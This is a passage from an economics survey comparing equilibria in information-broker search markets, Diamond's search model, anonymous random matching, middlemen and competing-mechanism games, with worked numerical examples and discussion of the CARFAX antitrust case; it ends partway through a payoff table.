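Mekonnen and Pakzad-Hurson add that between k* and k**, "almost all" competitive equilibria are less efficient than monopoly and better for the searcher. "Almost all" here refers to area. The efficient splits, in which the payoffs add up to exactly H, form one edge of the set of equilibria, and the splits that give the searcher exactly L form another. Edges have no area. This doesn't imply that an inefficient outcome is likely, since brokers who compete in the ordinary way end up on the efficient edge. By the same measure, almost all monopoly equilibria below k* are inefficient too.

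### Why more brokers don't restore competition

In the usual model of price collusion, each extra seller makes an agreement harder to keep. With n sellers, one who keeps to the agreement gets 1/n of the profit in every period, while one who undercuts the others can take nearly all of one period's profit before a price war begins. If sellers earn nothing in the price war, collusion requires a discount factor δ of at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two sellers and 0.9 for ten.

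Here, the searcher refuses an undercutting broker's offer at once, so the broker doesn't get even the first sale. It earns nothing from undercutting, however small its share under the agreement was. The searcher needs only one loyal rival to buy from, so adding brokers beyond the second doesn't affect its choice. Neither ε nor k** depends on the number of brokers, so the set of equilibria doesn't shrink towards the Bertrand outcome as that number grows.

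Unusually, the buyer enforces an agreement that may work against the buyer. Under monopoly terms at k = 0.1, the searcher turns down free information and pays for a coarser report. This is rational because loyalty brings free full reports from the next period on. But the loyal broker then loses its income as well, so both brokers would rather forgive the price cut and go back to charging 0.068. If the searcher expected that, loyalty would bring no reward, and the searcher would take the free report.

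### How the market for reports can collapse

The same strategies can support an outcome in which information benefits no one. In the "useless reports" row, each broker offers a free report that passes only the best 20% of goods. The goods that fail are worth 0.400 on average, which equals the searcher's expected payoff from continuing. The searcher therefore does just as well by ignoring the report and taking the first good unseen, and gets L, the same payoff as without brokers. Mekonnen and Pakzad-Hurson call this a no-trade equilibrium.

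A broker could try to revive the market by offering a useful report. At k = 0.1, buying a full report for 0.02 would be worth 0.560 to a searcher who expected the collapse to continue, compared with 0.5 for taking the good unseen. But refusing the offer would start a price war and raise the value of continuing from 0.400 to 0.553. The strict report would then be useful, because it identifies the few goods worth stopping for. Using it would be worth 0.622, so the searcher refuses the broker's offer.

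The collapse therefore lasts only if the useless reports are on offer. If the other brokers offered nothing, refusing would be worth only 0.553, and the broker with the full report could sell it. For the same reason, a monopolist's market can't collapse this way above k*. In the uniform example, these strategies can support a collapse at search costs of up to 0.18, well beyond the range in which they support every split.

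### Repeated sales without a stopping point

In *Product quality, reputation, and market structure*, Dana and Fong (2011) study sellers who, like the brokers, choose both price and quality in every period. Buyers learn the quality only after consuming the good. But they keep buying in every period, whereas a searcher leaves the market after taking a good.

According to Mekonnen and Pakzad-Hurson, in Dana and Fong's model a buyer has bargaining power against a monopolist if and only if the buyer has it against competing sellers. In the search model, a searcher who has bargaining power against a monopolist also has it against competing brokers, but the reverse isn't true. They attribute the difference to the searcher's stopping point. The value of a report depends on what the searcher expects from continuing, whereas the value of a meal today doesn't depend on what restaurants will offer next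 week.

Dana and Fong emphasize their finding that a few sellers may be able to sustain high quality when neither a monopolist nor a fully competitive market can, because a seller who cheats loses its reputation and also sets off a price war. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that market structure makes no difference to buyers, unless "bargaining power" means something narrower than access to good products. In both models, the threat of a price war can affect quality as well as price. It helps keep quality high in Dana and Fong's model, but in the search model it can also keep reports poor.

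### Should a regulator break up a monopoly?

Suppose a regulator can replace a single broker with several. If the search cost is above k*, the breakup can't increase the total surplus or make searchers worse off, whichever equilibrium the players reach. A regulator who cares only about efficiency should therefore leave the monopoly alone, and one who cares only about searchers should break it up, though the choice may make no difference in either case.

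For cars whose values differ by up to $10,000, a k of 0.1 means a search cost of $1,000 per car, and the surplus is about $1,530 per buyer. If the brokers compete after a breakup, the buyer gets all of it. If they collude on monopoly terms, nothing changes except that they share the profit. If the market collapses, the $1,530 is lost and the buyer is no better off. A pessimist who cares only about buyers therefore has no reason to prefer a breakup at this search cost.

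Up to k*, the possible outcomes are the same before and after a breakup. Mekonnen and Pakzad-Hurson extend their conclusions to this case by assuming that if two markets have the same set of possible totals, the players reach the same total in both. They assume the same about searchers' payoffs. A breakup then has no effect, but this result depends mostly on the assumption. If brokers instead behave as in the stationary equilibria, a breakup at k = 0.05 raises the searcher's payoff from 0.450 to 0.684 without reducing efficiency.

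Mekonnen and Pakzad-Hurson object to assuming stationary strategies in this market because that assumption excludes collusion and loyalty pricing, which regulators worry about. Their objection is a good reason not to assume that breaking up a broker will always start a price war, but it doesn't imply that the outcome would be the same with one broker as with five. A regulator would still need evidence about how brokers and buyers in the particular market respond to price cuts.

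The efficiency case for monopoly also holds only when search costs are high. Below k*, a monopolist's reports can be as wasteful as those of competing brokers, so making search easier can remove the guarantee of efficiency. If k falls from 0.1 to 0.08 under monopoly, the total goes from exactly 0.553 to anything between 0.420 and 0.600. The searcher is still better off, because even her lowest possible payoff is above the previous 0.400.

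### What the CARFAX case decided

Mekonnen and Pakzad-Hurson see a similar trade-off in CARFAX's successful defence of its short-term contracts. The appeal court's June 2018 ruling in *Maxon Hyundai Mazda v. Carfax, Inc*, as published by FindLaw, supports a narrower reading.

The plaintiffs were dealerships that sell used cars, not people searching for one, according to an earlier order by the trial judge (Nathan 2014, *Maxon Hyundai Mazda v. Carfax, Inc*). More than 450 of them sued together, in what F&I and Showroom's *Mass Action Lawsuit Against Carfax Dismissed* (2016) calls a "mass action" rather than a class action. They objected to CARFAX's exclusive agreements with two listing websites, Autotrader and Cars.com, and to its agreements with car manufacturers.

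Both sides agreed that the court would assume the dealers' definition of the market and decide only whether the agreements had shut competitors out of enough of that market to break the law. CARFAX won because the dealers had not shown this. Their expert had left out some competing reports and counted agreements that weren't exclusive. According to FindLaw, the trial judge accepted that a reasonable jury could find that the website agreements had locked dealers into buying from CARFAX.

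The length of the contracts mattered for a different reason than in the model. Compass Lexecon (2016), the consulting firm of CARFAX's expert witness, quotes the trial judge's finding that the agreements with manufacturers were "sufficiently short-term and/or terminable" that they couldn't have foreclosed competition. The agreements were for promoting CARFAX's reports, not for selling them to a buyer one at a time. The appeal ruling doesn't settle whether a monopolist provides better information than competing firms would.

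The case doesn't fit the model's definition of monopoly either. AutoCheck was already selling vehicle histories, and in the model even a broker with a small share gives the searcher an inside option. The equilibria are the same whether two brokers split the sales 90/10 or equally.

### If brokers can't tell buyers apart

All these results assume that brokers know the searcher's cost and how the searcher values goods. Mekonnen and Pakzad-Hurson defend this assumption for digital markets, where firms can learn much from cookies and past purchases. The assumption also explains why their monopolist is so efficient, since a seller who knows exactly what each buyer will pay has no reason to turn anyone away.

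A monopolist who can't tell buyers apart may price some of them out. Suppose some searchers have a search cost of 0.18 instead of 0.1, and the broker still charges everyone 0.068 for the report with a pass mark of 0.553. The report is worth only 0.024 to the high-cost searchers, so they refuse it and take the first good unseen. Full information would have raised total surplus by 0.08 for each of them. Free reports from competing brokers would bring them back into the market, so competition could increase efficiency here. Mekonnen and Pakzad-Hurson accept this, but argue that the waste they identify would still reduce efficiency. Which effect is larger is an open question.

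Hidden types could also make collusion harder. Suppose two brokers charge monopoly terms and one offers a full report for just under 0.05. A low-cost searcher turns it down, but a high-cost one buys it. This offer is more profitable than keeping to the agreement if high-cost searchers make up more than about 60% of the market. With ten brokers, each has less to lose, and the threshold falls to roughly 25%. The number of brokers therefore matters again when types are hidden, as it does in ordinary price collusion.

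Other work on search suggests that what sellers know about buyers can matter as much as how many sellers there are. In *Competitive Information Disclosure in Search Markets*, sellers who can track what buyers have already learned may all provide as little information as a monopolist would. If buyers are anonymous, there is an equilibrium in which sellers reveal everything as search costs vanish. A regulator who wants better information might therefore achieve more by limiting tracking than by breaking up a broker. However, buyers in that model visit sellers one at a time, so they can't use one seller's offer to get a better one from another in the same period.

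## Search markets in which the split is determined

Competing brokers can sustain many outcomes partly because the searcher can refuse one broker and still buy from another in the same period. Shoppers who have to visit sellers one at a time can't do this, and competition among the sellers may then have no effect. *A Model of Price Adjustment* (Diamond, 1971) studies a market with many identical stores and many consumers. In each period, every store sets a price and every consumer visits one store. Consumers learn a store's price only by going in, and then either buy and stop searching or try another store in the next period.

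### How a small search cost leads to the monopoly price

Suppose that a consumer who accepts a price p buys 1 − p units, and stores have no costs. A store earns p(1 − p) from each consumer who buys, which is highest at the monopoly price of 0.50. The consumer gains (1 − p)²/2. Each further visit to a store costs the consumer k = 0.02.

If everyone expects stores to charge 0.20, buying at that price is worth 0.32 to a consumer. Walking out to find it elsewhere is worth 0.30, the same as buying here at 0.225. A store can therefore charge 0.225 without losing customers, and all the stores do. Once consumers expect 0.225, they will pay up to 0.252, and so on. At the tenth step, the price reaches 0.50 and stops rising. Consumers would now pay up to 0.54, but at that price they would buy so much less that the store would earn 0.248 instead of 0.25.

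A lower search cost only makes the steps smaller. With a cost of 0.0002, the price takes 975 steps to reach the same level. Diamond proves that the price reaches the monopoly level in finite time even if consumers adjust their expectations gradually, as long as the adjustments don't become vanishingly small. Whitmeyer (2020) gives a short version of the argument, which is that a store charging any price below the monopoly price can raise it slightly without losing sales.

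Entry by more stores uses up the sellers' profits without lowering the price consumers pay. If 1,000 consumers arrive each period, the stores earn 250 in total. If keeping a store open costs 25 per period, the market can support ten stores, each charging 0.50 and making no profit after this cost.

### What a refusal can bring

Diamond's stores don't have to beat rival offers. A store that cut its price from 0.50 to 0.45 would attract no extra visitors, because buyers couldn't see the new price from outside. Each meeting also consists of only one price and one answer, but this matters less. In *Competitive Information Disclosure in Search Markets*, Simon Board and Jay Lu cite a 2014 paper by Board and Marek Pycia in which the result still holds when sellers make several offers to each buyer.

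In these markets, a buyer gets no reward for refusing an offer, and this is the premise that matters most for whether a folk theorem holds. The next store doesn't know what happened in the last one and charges the same price. But in a market with a fixed set of traders, a buyer who refuses an improper offer may later get the good for free, because the other traders have learned what happened.

Diamond also considers stores whose number of customers depends on their past prices. The long-run price is then below the monopoly price. It is still above zero, because a store charging nothing has no future profits to lose by raising its price.

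Regular customers can support almost any price in between. Suppose consumers buy in every period, return to the same store each time, and leave it for good if it charges more than the usual price. At a usual price of 0.20, a store earns 0.160 per customer each period. Charging 0.225 would bring in 0.175 once and nothing afterwards, so the store keeps its price at 0.20 for any discount factor δ above about 0.08. At δ = 0.9, any price from 0.003 to 0.50 can last. The customers' threat to leave is credible if they expect a store that has overcharged them to do it again, since they can visit another store just as easily. They need to remember only what their own store charged.

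### When sellers control what buyers learn

Board and Lu apply Diamond's reasoning to sellers who choose how much to tell buyers about a product with a fixed price. Suppose many shops sell the same book. A buyer gains 1 from buying it if it is useful and loses 1 if it isn't, and initially thinks it has a 30% chance of being useful. Each shop can let the buyer read sample pages and, based on those pages, recommend the book or advise against it.

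A monopolist would always recommend the book when it is useful, and would recommend it when it is useless just often enough that a recommended book is useful half the time. The buyer then buys in 60% of cases and gains nothing on average.

If the shops can see what a buyer has already learned, this is also the only equilibrium with many competing shops. Suppose all the shops' recommendations were right 90% of the time and visiting another shop cost 0.02. One shop could lower its reliability to 88.2%. A buyer with this recommendation gains 0.764 by buying now. The next shop would confirm it with a probability of 98%, raising the gain to 0.8, so visiting that shop is also worth 0.98 × 0.8 − 0.02 = 0.764. The buyer therefore buys now, and the first shop sells in 34.0% of cases instead of 33.3%. Every shop has this incentive until reliability falls to 50%.

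If shops can't tell new visitors from old ones, they have to give everyone the same sample, so a second visit provides a real second opinion. The visit is worthwhile if there is more than a 2% chance that it would save the buyer from a useless book. To keep the buyer from making a second visit, the first shop has to make its recommendations about 98% reliable. The buyer's expected gain rises from zero to 0.294, close to the 0.30 that full information would bring.

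A shop can weaken this competition even with little information about the buyer. Board and Lu find that if the shop can see that the buyer has visited another shop, but not what the buyer learned there, the monopoly report is again the only outcome in the single-book example. Buyers could pay to avoid being tracked, but this mostly benefits other buyers, because shops then give everyone more information. There is no equilibrium in which all buyers pay, however small the cost.

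Anonymity doesn't always determine the outcome. If an anonymous buyer initially thinks the book has a 60% chance of being useful, there are three equilibria, worth about 0.20, 0.22 and 0.59 to the buyer. This is not a folk theorem, because there are only three possible payoffs. In the equilibrium worth 0.20, the shops reveal nothing, so buyers have no reason to visit a second shop.

There can also be more than one equilibrium when shops know what buyers have learned, if the shops sell both a cheap and an expensive version of the book. In one equilibrium, shops reveal so much that they never sell the cheap version. A shop could gain by revealing much less, but when the search cost is low, buyers leave unless the reduction is small. Similarly, when two people bargain in whole cents, the smallest cut a proposer can make in the other player's share is too large for that player to accept.

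### What buyers can see before they visit

In other models, each seller has a different product, and learning about one reveals nothing about the others. He and Li (2023), in *Competitive information disclosure in random search markets*, find that if buyers visit sellers at random, then in any symmetric equilibrium without randomized strategies, nobody searches beyond the first seller and buyers gain nothing from competition.

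Au and Whitmeyer (2021), in *Attraction Versus Persuasion*, get the same result when buyers discover how informative a seller is only after visiting. If sellers can advertise this in advance, for example by promising a test drive, the result can be the opposite, because buyers visit sellers who promise more information earlier. With ten sellers, all ten reveal everything in the only symmetric equilibrium if at least 23% of products are high quality. With two sellers, the share has to be above 50%. If high quality is rarer, sellers choose at random how much to reveal.

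Mekonnen and Pakzad-Hurson describe all of this literature as leading to Diamond's outcome, in which the first seller takes the entire surplus. Their description is accurate when sellers hide how much information they will reveal, but not when they advertise it.

Whether prices are visible matters even more. In *Attraction Via Prices and Information* (Au and Whitmeyer, 2024), sellers post their prices but can hide how informative they will be. They reveal nothing useful, so all their products look the same, and competition drives the price down to cost. If products cost nothing to make, half of them suit a buyer, a suitable one is worth 1, and a visit costs 0.05, the buyer pays nothing for the first product and gains 0.45 on average. The buyer takes the whole surplus, but it is smaller than with better information. If sellers also post how informative they will be, they reveal everything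 and charge varying prices. Sellers always prefer this, while buyers prefer it only if there are enough sellers.

When buyers differ in their search costs, the outcome falls between these extremes. Hwang and Hwang, in *Competitive Information Disclosure with Heterogeneous Consumer Search*, find that sellers reveal only part of what they could, even as the number of sellers grows without limit. *Limits of Disclosure in Search Markets* (2025) similarly finds that sellers in large markets conceal all differences among products that aren't good enough to make a buyer with a positive search cost stop searching.

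### Strangers who keep meeting

Members of a group that stays together can punish each other even if no two of them expect to meet again. Suppose four people are matched at random into two pairs in each period, and each pair plays the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section. Each player gets 6 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 7 and the partner gets 0. No player knows who their partner is or sees what the other pair does.

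Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that cooperation can survive in such groups if everyone who encounters a defection defects from then on. The first defector gets 7 instead of 6. In the next period there are two defectors, who meet each other with probability 1/3. Otherwise each of them meets a cooperator and gets 7, and then everyone defects. No one gains by defecting first if δ is at least 1/3, compared with 1/6 for two people who always play each other.

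The victim of the first defection must also be willing to spread it. A patient victim might prefer to cooperate with the next partner, giving up some money today to keep one more cooperator in the group a little longer. In this example, cooperating is the better choice if δ is above 3/4, so the threat isn't credible. Glenn Ellison solved this problem in 1994. One of his methods divides time into separate games. If δ is 0.9 and the players treat every third period as part of the same game, the discount factor within each game is 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the threat works again.

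These results are about cooperation in one game. To support any feasible payoffs above the players' minimums, economists first let players observe more. Kandori assumed labels that show whether a player has broken the rules. In Deb's *Cooperation and Community Responsibility* (2008), players only announce, before each meeting, a name that nobody can check. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching* (Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) proves the folk theorem without labels, names or messages, for patient players who see only their own matches, if the game satisfies full dimensionality.

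The theorem doesn't apply to Diamond's market, because consumers buy once and leave, so a store faces no later punishment for how it treats them. A large market is another obstacle, because the number of people who know of a defection can at most double each period. The news takes at least ten periods to reach everyone in a group of 1,000, and it never reaches everyone in a continuum of traders.

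The strategies also depend on everyone being willing to cooperate. In the group of four, one person who always defected would soon end all cooperation. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that no strategy can sustain cooperation in the anonymous Prisoner's Dilemma if some players may always take the same action and the probabilities of different numbers of such players vary smoothly enough. For large anonymous markets, this result seems a better guide than the folk theorem, since some people in any large group will probably ignore the rules.

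### Traders who can look up the past

Records make punishment easier because traders can use them to single out the offender. Onuchic (2022), in *Informed intermediaries*, studies a market without courts, where a buyer receives an asset and then decides whether to pay. Some traders, called informed, can see everyone's past trades. They may refuse to deal with anyone who has defaulted, and an informed trader who breaks this boycott is boycotted too.

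The seller names the price, but can't ask for more than the buyer would rather pay than risk exclusion. If τ is the probability that a default leads to exclusion, the highest such price is

price = τ × (value of the asset to a buyer in good standing − value to an excluded buyer).

Suppose the two values are 100 and 60. A buyer who is certain to be excluded will pay up to 40, one who faces an even chance of exclusion will pay up to 20, and one who faces no punishment will pay nothing. The severity of the boycott therefore determines the price, although in the full model it also affects the two values. The seller trades only if the price covers what the seller gives up.

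If traders are patient and enough of them are informed, at least two kinds of equilibrium are possible. In one, the informed traders punish each other lightly and everyone else harshly. All worthwhile trades take place, and informed traders profit by buying cheaply and selling at higher prices. In the other, nobody punishes an uninformed buyer for cheating an uninformed seller, so uninformed traders can't trade with each other. They have to go through an informed trader, which wastes some of the surplus.

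Onuchic doesn't prove that every split is possible. The paper suggests that the equilibria best for informed traders are the most likely, since those traders do the punishing. They can gain from blocking trade between the others, even though this is inefficient. Onuchic compares them to fences who buy stolen goods from burglars and to brokers in Italian corruption networks.

A record of past purchases doesn't always lead to several equilibria. In *Repeated trade with imperfect information about previous transactions* (Dilmé, 2025), one buyer deals with a new seller at every moment. Each seller sees the earlier prices and a noisy record of the buyer's purchases. Suppose the good is worth either 1 or 3 to the buyer, with equal probability. Without a record, each seller would charge 3 and earn 1.5 on average, because a price of 1, which the buyer always accepts, would earn only 1.

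With a perfect record, a buyer who values the good at 3 would refuse a price of 2.9. By accepting, the buyer would gain only 0.1 today and reveal that they can afford high prices, while refusing would lead later sellers to charge 1. Sellers therefore charge 1 from the start, as Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole found in 1988 for a single seller. Dilmé shows that the price approaches 1 as the record becomes more precise and 3 as it becomes pure noise.

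The record gives the buyer a reward for refusing, which consumers in Diamond's market lack. The equilibrium is still unique among those Dilmé considers, in which behaviour depends only on the current price and on how likely the sellers think the buyer is to value the good highly. Each seller also meets the buyer only once, so later buyers or sellers can't reward or punish that seller.

Dilmé finds that more precise records tend to help the buyer, because a record of refusals can make the buyer seem unwilling to pay much. Tracking hurts the buyer in the bookshop example because a record of what the buyer has learned allows the next shop to withhold a second opinion. A regulator deciding whether to limit tracking would need to know which kind of record sellers mainly use.

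### Middlemen who buy and resell

Most search models of middlemen determine the split because they assume a rule for sharing the surplus or consider only stationary strategies. Rubinstein and Wolinsky started this literature in 1987 with a model in which middlemen are useful if they find consumers faster than producers do. Suppose a consumer values a good at 1, a producer has a 40% chance of meeting a consumer, and a middleman has a 60% chance. If traders always split the gain equally, a consumer pays 0.50 for the good, so it is worth 0.20 to the producer and 0.30 to the middleman. The middleman therefore buys it from the producer for 0.25, halfway between those values.

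These prices follow from the assumption of an equal split. If consumers instead kept only a tenth of the gain, the middleman would pay 0.45. The model explains when middlemen will be active, but not why traders divide the gain one way rather than another.

Nguyen, Subramanian and Berry (2018), in *Searching and Bargaining with Middlemen*, replace the sharing rule with offers that traders can accept or refuse in a network of producers, middlemen and consumers. They study large populations and stationary strategies. As traders become more patient, the middleman's fee per trade approaches zero. Middlemen earn money only by reselling goods, while producers and consumers lose almost nothing by waiting for a better deal. A middleman may still earn a positive total from many small fees.

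This result might not hold if traders could see how middlemen had behaved. Nguyen and colleagues' middlemen stay in the market permanently, so others could punish them. In Onuchic's market, punishments affect what a middleman earns.

### Conditions compared

Lowering the search cost can have opposite effects in different markets. In Diamond's market, any positive search cost leads to the monopoly price, so lowering the cost changes nothing until it reaches zero. With anonymous buyers and a single book, a lower cost can push sellers towards full information. With one broker, any feasible split can be an equilibrium if the cost is below k*. The table compares these markets by who meets again, which offers a buyer can compare, and what traders know about the past.

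| Market | Repeated contact | Offers a buyer can compare | Observed history | Cost of search | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond's stores | No | One at a time | None | Any positive cost | Monopoly price |
| Stores with regular customers | Yes | One at a time | Customers remember their own store's prices | Positive | Wide range of prices if stores are patient |
| Shops selling one book to tracked buyers | No | One at a time | What the buyer has learned | Any positive cost | Monopoly report |
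| Shops selling one book to anonymous buyers | No | One at a time | None | Close to zero | Nearly full information, or little or none if buyers start out optimistic |
| Sellers who post prices but hide information | No | All prices | None | Positive | Price equal to cost |
| One broker | Yes | One | All offers and purchases | Up to k* | Every feasible split |
| One broker | Yes | One | All offers and purchases | Above k* | Broker takes the whole surplus |
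| Several brokers | Yes | All, in the same period | All offers and purchases | Up to k* | Every feasible split |
| Strangers matched at random | Within the group | None | Own matches only | None | Every feasible payoff above the minimums, if players are patient and the game has full dimensionality |
| Onuchic's asset market | Within the group | One at a time | Informed traders see all past trades | Waiting for a partner | Several kinds of equilibrium |
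| Dilmé's repeat buyer | Only the buyer stays | One at a time | Past prices and a noisy record of purchases | None | One equilibrium in Markov strategies |

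## Intermediaries that compete in contracts

In most of the markets discussed so far, traders enforce a split of the surplus by threatening to behave differently later, so they have to deal with each other more than once. Sellers who can commit to a pricing rule in advance can make such threats work in a market that opens only once.

Suppose two sellers with no costs offer the same good, and three buyers each value one unit at 1. If the sellers only post prices, competition drives the price to zero, which is the Bertrand outcome. Ghosh and Han (2016), in *Repeated Competing Mechanisms*, point out that price-matching contracts can prevent this. Suppose both sellers charge 0.8 and promise to match any lower price that a buyer reports. Each can expect half of the sales, worth 1.2. A seller who cuts the price to 0.7 attracts no extra customers, because the rival's buyers get the same price from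 the rival, and so earns only 1.05. Without the guarantee, the seller would have earned 2.1 by selling to all three buyers.

In *Competing Mechanisms*, Peters finds the same device on the travel site CheapAir, which promised to refund the difference if a competitor cut the price of a flight after a customer had booked it. Customers can also reveal rivals' prices without stating them, since a customer who passes up an offer may know of a cheaper one elsewhere. Amazon offered Peters a two-year warranty for $77.99, then one for $56.99 when Peters went to the cart without it.

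Economists study such markets as competing-mechanism games. Several principals, such as sellers or platforms, each commit to a mechanism, a rule that turns agents' messages into terms of trade. The agents, such as buyers, see all the mechanisms and send each principal a private message. No principal can make a rule depend directly on a rival's rule, but the agents' messages can contain information about it. The information brokers in the search market had much less power to commit, since they could bind themselves only to the report they were selling at the time.

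### Letting the buyers set the price

A price-matching guarantee is enough to respond to a rival that posts a lower price. But the rival might offer a more complicated rule, such as a price that depends on what buyers report about the first seller. To respond to that, the first seller needs a rule that depends on the rival's rule, which itself depends on the first seller's rule, and so on without end. Larry Epstein and Michael Peters showed in 1999 that agents can in principle describe such rules, but the messages are too complicated to use in practice.

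*Mechanism Games With Multiple Principals and Three or More Agents* (Yamashita, 2010) avoids the problem by having agents tell each principal what to do, without explaining why. Under a recommendation mechanism, a principal adopts the terms that all the agents, or all but one, recommend. Otherwise, the principal makes a fixed decision.

In the example, each seller commits to charge the price that at least two of the three buyers recommend, or 0.8 if no two agree.

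1. If both sellers have committed to this rule, all three buyers recommend 0.8 to both and then choose a seller at random.
2. If one seller has offered anything else, all three tell the other seller to charge 0 and buy there.

If seller 2 posts a price of 0.7 instead, the buyers tell seller 1 to charge nothing, and seller 2 earns 0 instead of 1.2. A more elaborate offer wouldn't help, because each buyer can get the good free from seller 1. Seller 2 would have to leave the three buyers with at least 3 in total, which is the whole surplus.

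The buyers are willing to carry out this punishment, since each gains 1 from a free good and only 0.3 by buying at 0.7. A buyer who recommended a different price to seller 1 wouldn't change the price, because the other two would still agree. Seller 1 would rather not give the good away, but is already committed to the buyers' decision. In bargaining under unanimity, by contrast, a punishment could fail if any of the people carrying it out preferred not to.

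The buyers' behavior before anyone deviates is harder to believe. All three recommend 0.8 although they would all prefer 0, and any two of them could get the good for free by recommending 0 to a seller. Recommending 0.8 is weakly dominated by recommending 0, as are the votes against generous offers in Haller's strategies by votes in favor. The price-matching guarantee doesn't have this weakness if buyers must show proof of the lower price.

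The same strategies support any price from 0 to 1, and so any division of the surplus between sellers and buyers. They can also support no trade. If all three buyers recommended a price of 2 to both sellers, nobody would buy, and a seller who offered something better would lose every customer to a rival giving the good away. *Competing Mechanisms with Multi-Unit Consumer Demand* studies a market where people buy several units, and finds an equilibrium in which the firms take the entire consumer surplus if all consumers are of one type.

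### Why three agents

Two buyers would be enough in this example if each seller charged 0 only when both buyers asked for it. Both buyers gain from the punishment, so neither would block it.

The third agent matters when one agent would rather not punish, because the other two still agree and the refusal changes nothing. With only two agents, a principal who hears conflicting recommendations can't tell which agent is departing from the plan. Either agent could start a punishment without cause if one recommendation were enough, or prevent it if both were required.

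An early paper by Yamashita, *Recommendation Mechanisms and Mechanism Design with Multiple Principals, and Multiple Agents*, handles two agents by having the principal punish both if they disagree. It also gives an example with a simpler rule. A retailer sells a product for 10 and needs a component from each of two manufacturers. Each component costs 1 to make, and the retailer pays each manufacturer 1 and keeps 8. A rival retailer could normally win them over by paying slightly more, but the first retailer has promised to pay each of them 10, and produce nothing, if both report that the rival has deviated. To attract both, the rival would have to pay at least 20 in total, which is more than the 10 the product sells for.

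### One meeting instead of many

Peters illustrates Yamashita's idea with a Prisoner's Dilemma between two principals. Each principal gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets −1. Three agents get 2 each if both principals cooperate and 0 otherwise.

If the principals choose their actions once, both defect. But suppose each commits to do what a majority of the agents recommend. The agents recommend cooperation, but if either principal refuses to commit, they tell the other to defect, and the one who refused gets at most 0 instead of 2. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even though the principals interact only once, so their patience doesn't matter.

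Unequal payoffs are possible too. Suppose the agents toss a coin in public after the principals have committed themselves. On heads they recommend that both principals cooperate, and on tails they recommend that only principal 1 cooperate. The expected payoffs are then 0.5 for principal 1 and 2.5 for principal 2. Both principals expect more than the 0 they would get by refusing to commit, so neither refuses.

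Ghosh and Han prove that when nobody has private information, the lower bound on a principal's payoff is the minimax payoff, as in a repeated game. They also find that this bound stays the same if the principals meet repeatedly and the players are patient, so commitment and a few well-informed agents already support every outcome that repetition would. With private information, repetition does add outcomes, because agents who misbehave can be punished later.

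### The general theorem

In Yamashita's theorem, agents may have private information, such as how much they value a good. An allocation specifies what the principals do for each possible combination of this information. It is incentive compatible if no agent can gain by misreporting. With at least three agents, an allocation is the outcome of a pure-strategy equilibrium if and only if it is incentive compatible and gives every principal at least a certain threshold payoff. For principal j, the threshold is

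wⱼ = min over the others' mechanisms of [ max over j's mechanisms of ( j's lowest payoff in any equilibrium among the agents ) ].

Working out the threshold requires knowing how agents might behave under every possible combination of mechanisms. Peters and Troncoso Valverde (2012) object in *A Folk Theorem for Competing Mechanisms* that the threshold therefore does little more than restate the definition of equilibrium.

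Peters and Troncoso Valverde's own theorem uses conditions that one can check directly. They compare the market with a central designer, like the one Roger Myerson studied in 1979, who collects everyone's private information and tells everyone what to do. The designer can't force anyone to take part, but can direct the others to punish a person who refuses. They prove that with seven or more players, competing mechanisms can support every outcome such a designer could implement. Their model does not separate principals from agents, so the players who make commitments can also have private information.

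The main difficulty is that a punishment may depend on private information that the punishers would rather not report truthfully. Peters and Troncoso Valverde solve this by having all players publish their information in encrypted form before they know whether anyone has deviated. Players still expect the agreed outcome at that stage, so they have a reason to be honest.

In the simplest example of encryption, a player multiplies the secret number by two keys. If the secret is 7 and the keys are 2 and 5, the player publishes 70. Someone who knows only that one key is 2 can work out that the secret times the other key is 35, but the secret could still be any number other than zero. Each key goes to three people, so the others can ignore one false report about it. The six key holders and the sender make seven players.

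The theorem doesn't make good outcomes more likely than bad ones. A central designer could implement an efficient division of the surplus, but could also run a cartel. Peters concludes that even digital markets with many sellers and easy entry have no counterpart to the First Welfare Theorem, the standard result that competitive markets waste nothing. Peters would study the whole set of outcomes that the market can support rather than try to predict a single one.

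### Is the threshold right?

Balázs Szentes questioned Yamashita's threshold in 2009 with an example described in *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment* (Han and Xiong, 2022). Two principals each choose heads or tails. Principal 1 wins 1 from principal 2 if the choices match and loses 1 otherwise. Three agents don't care who wins. Whichever side principal 1 commits to, the agents can tell principal 2 to choose the other, so principal 1 loses in equilibrium. Szentes argued that a principal should be free not to commit and to choose an action later, when the agents can no longer respond.

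This example no longer works if the principals can randomize, because principal 1 can guarantee an expected payoff of 0 by committing to toss a coin. In the next objection, the principals can randomize and some payoffs are still below the proposed bound.

Attar, Campioni and colleagues (2021), in *Competing Mechanisms and Folk Theorems*, add the choice of whom to deal with, which most buyers have. They suggest thinking of the principals as teams, such as law firms, and the agents as people who can each join at most one. In their first example, two firms compete for two lawyers. Firm 1 always earns 0. Firm 2 can earn up to 10 if exactly one lawyer joins it, but makes a large loss if both or neither join.

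Firm 2's offer depends on how likely firm 1 is to choose the first of its two possible policies if both lawyers join it. If this probability is above 0.4, firm 2 can make an offer that lawyer 1 will accept whatever lawyer 2 does, and lawyer 2 then joins firm 1. If it is 0.4 or less, firm 2 can make a different offer that attracts lawyer 2 and leaves lawyer 1 to firm 1. Firm 2 can therefore always get 10 when the firms' policies can depend only on who joins.

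Now suppose lawyer 1 can send firm 1 one extra message. If both lawyers join firm 1, the message reduces the probability of the first policy from somewhere above 0.4 to zero. Lawyer 1 decides whether to send it after seeing firm 2's offer, so firm 2 no longer knows which probability to respond to. If firm 2 departs from the plan, the lawyers may choose firms at random or both join firm 2, and the risk of a large loss outweighs any possible gain. With this message available, any payoff from 0 to 10 is an equilibrium payoff for firm 2.

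The example has only two agents, and firm 1 punishes firm 2 indirectly, through the lawyers' failure to coordinate. Attar and colleagues also show that the result still holds if firms keep some choices open until the end, as Szentes wanted, or if lawyers can send messages to a firm without joining it. A bound calculated only from the players' possible actions can therefore exclude equilibrium outcomes.

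### Agents who talk to only one principal

In the second example, by contrast, outcomes above the threshold are not equilibria. Agents can send messages only to the principal they join. Agent 1 always joins principal 1, and agents 2 and 3 always join principal 2. Each principal has three actions, and each cell lists principal 1's payoff first.

| | Principal 2 plays A | Principal 2 plays B | Principal 2 plays C |
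|---|---|---|---|
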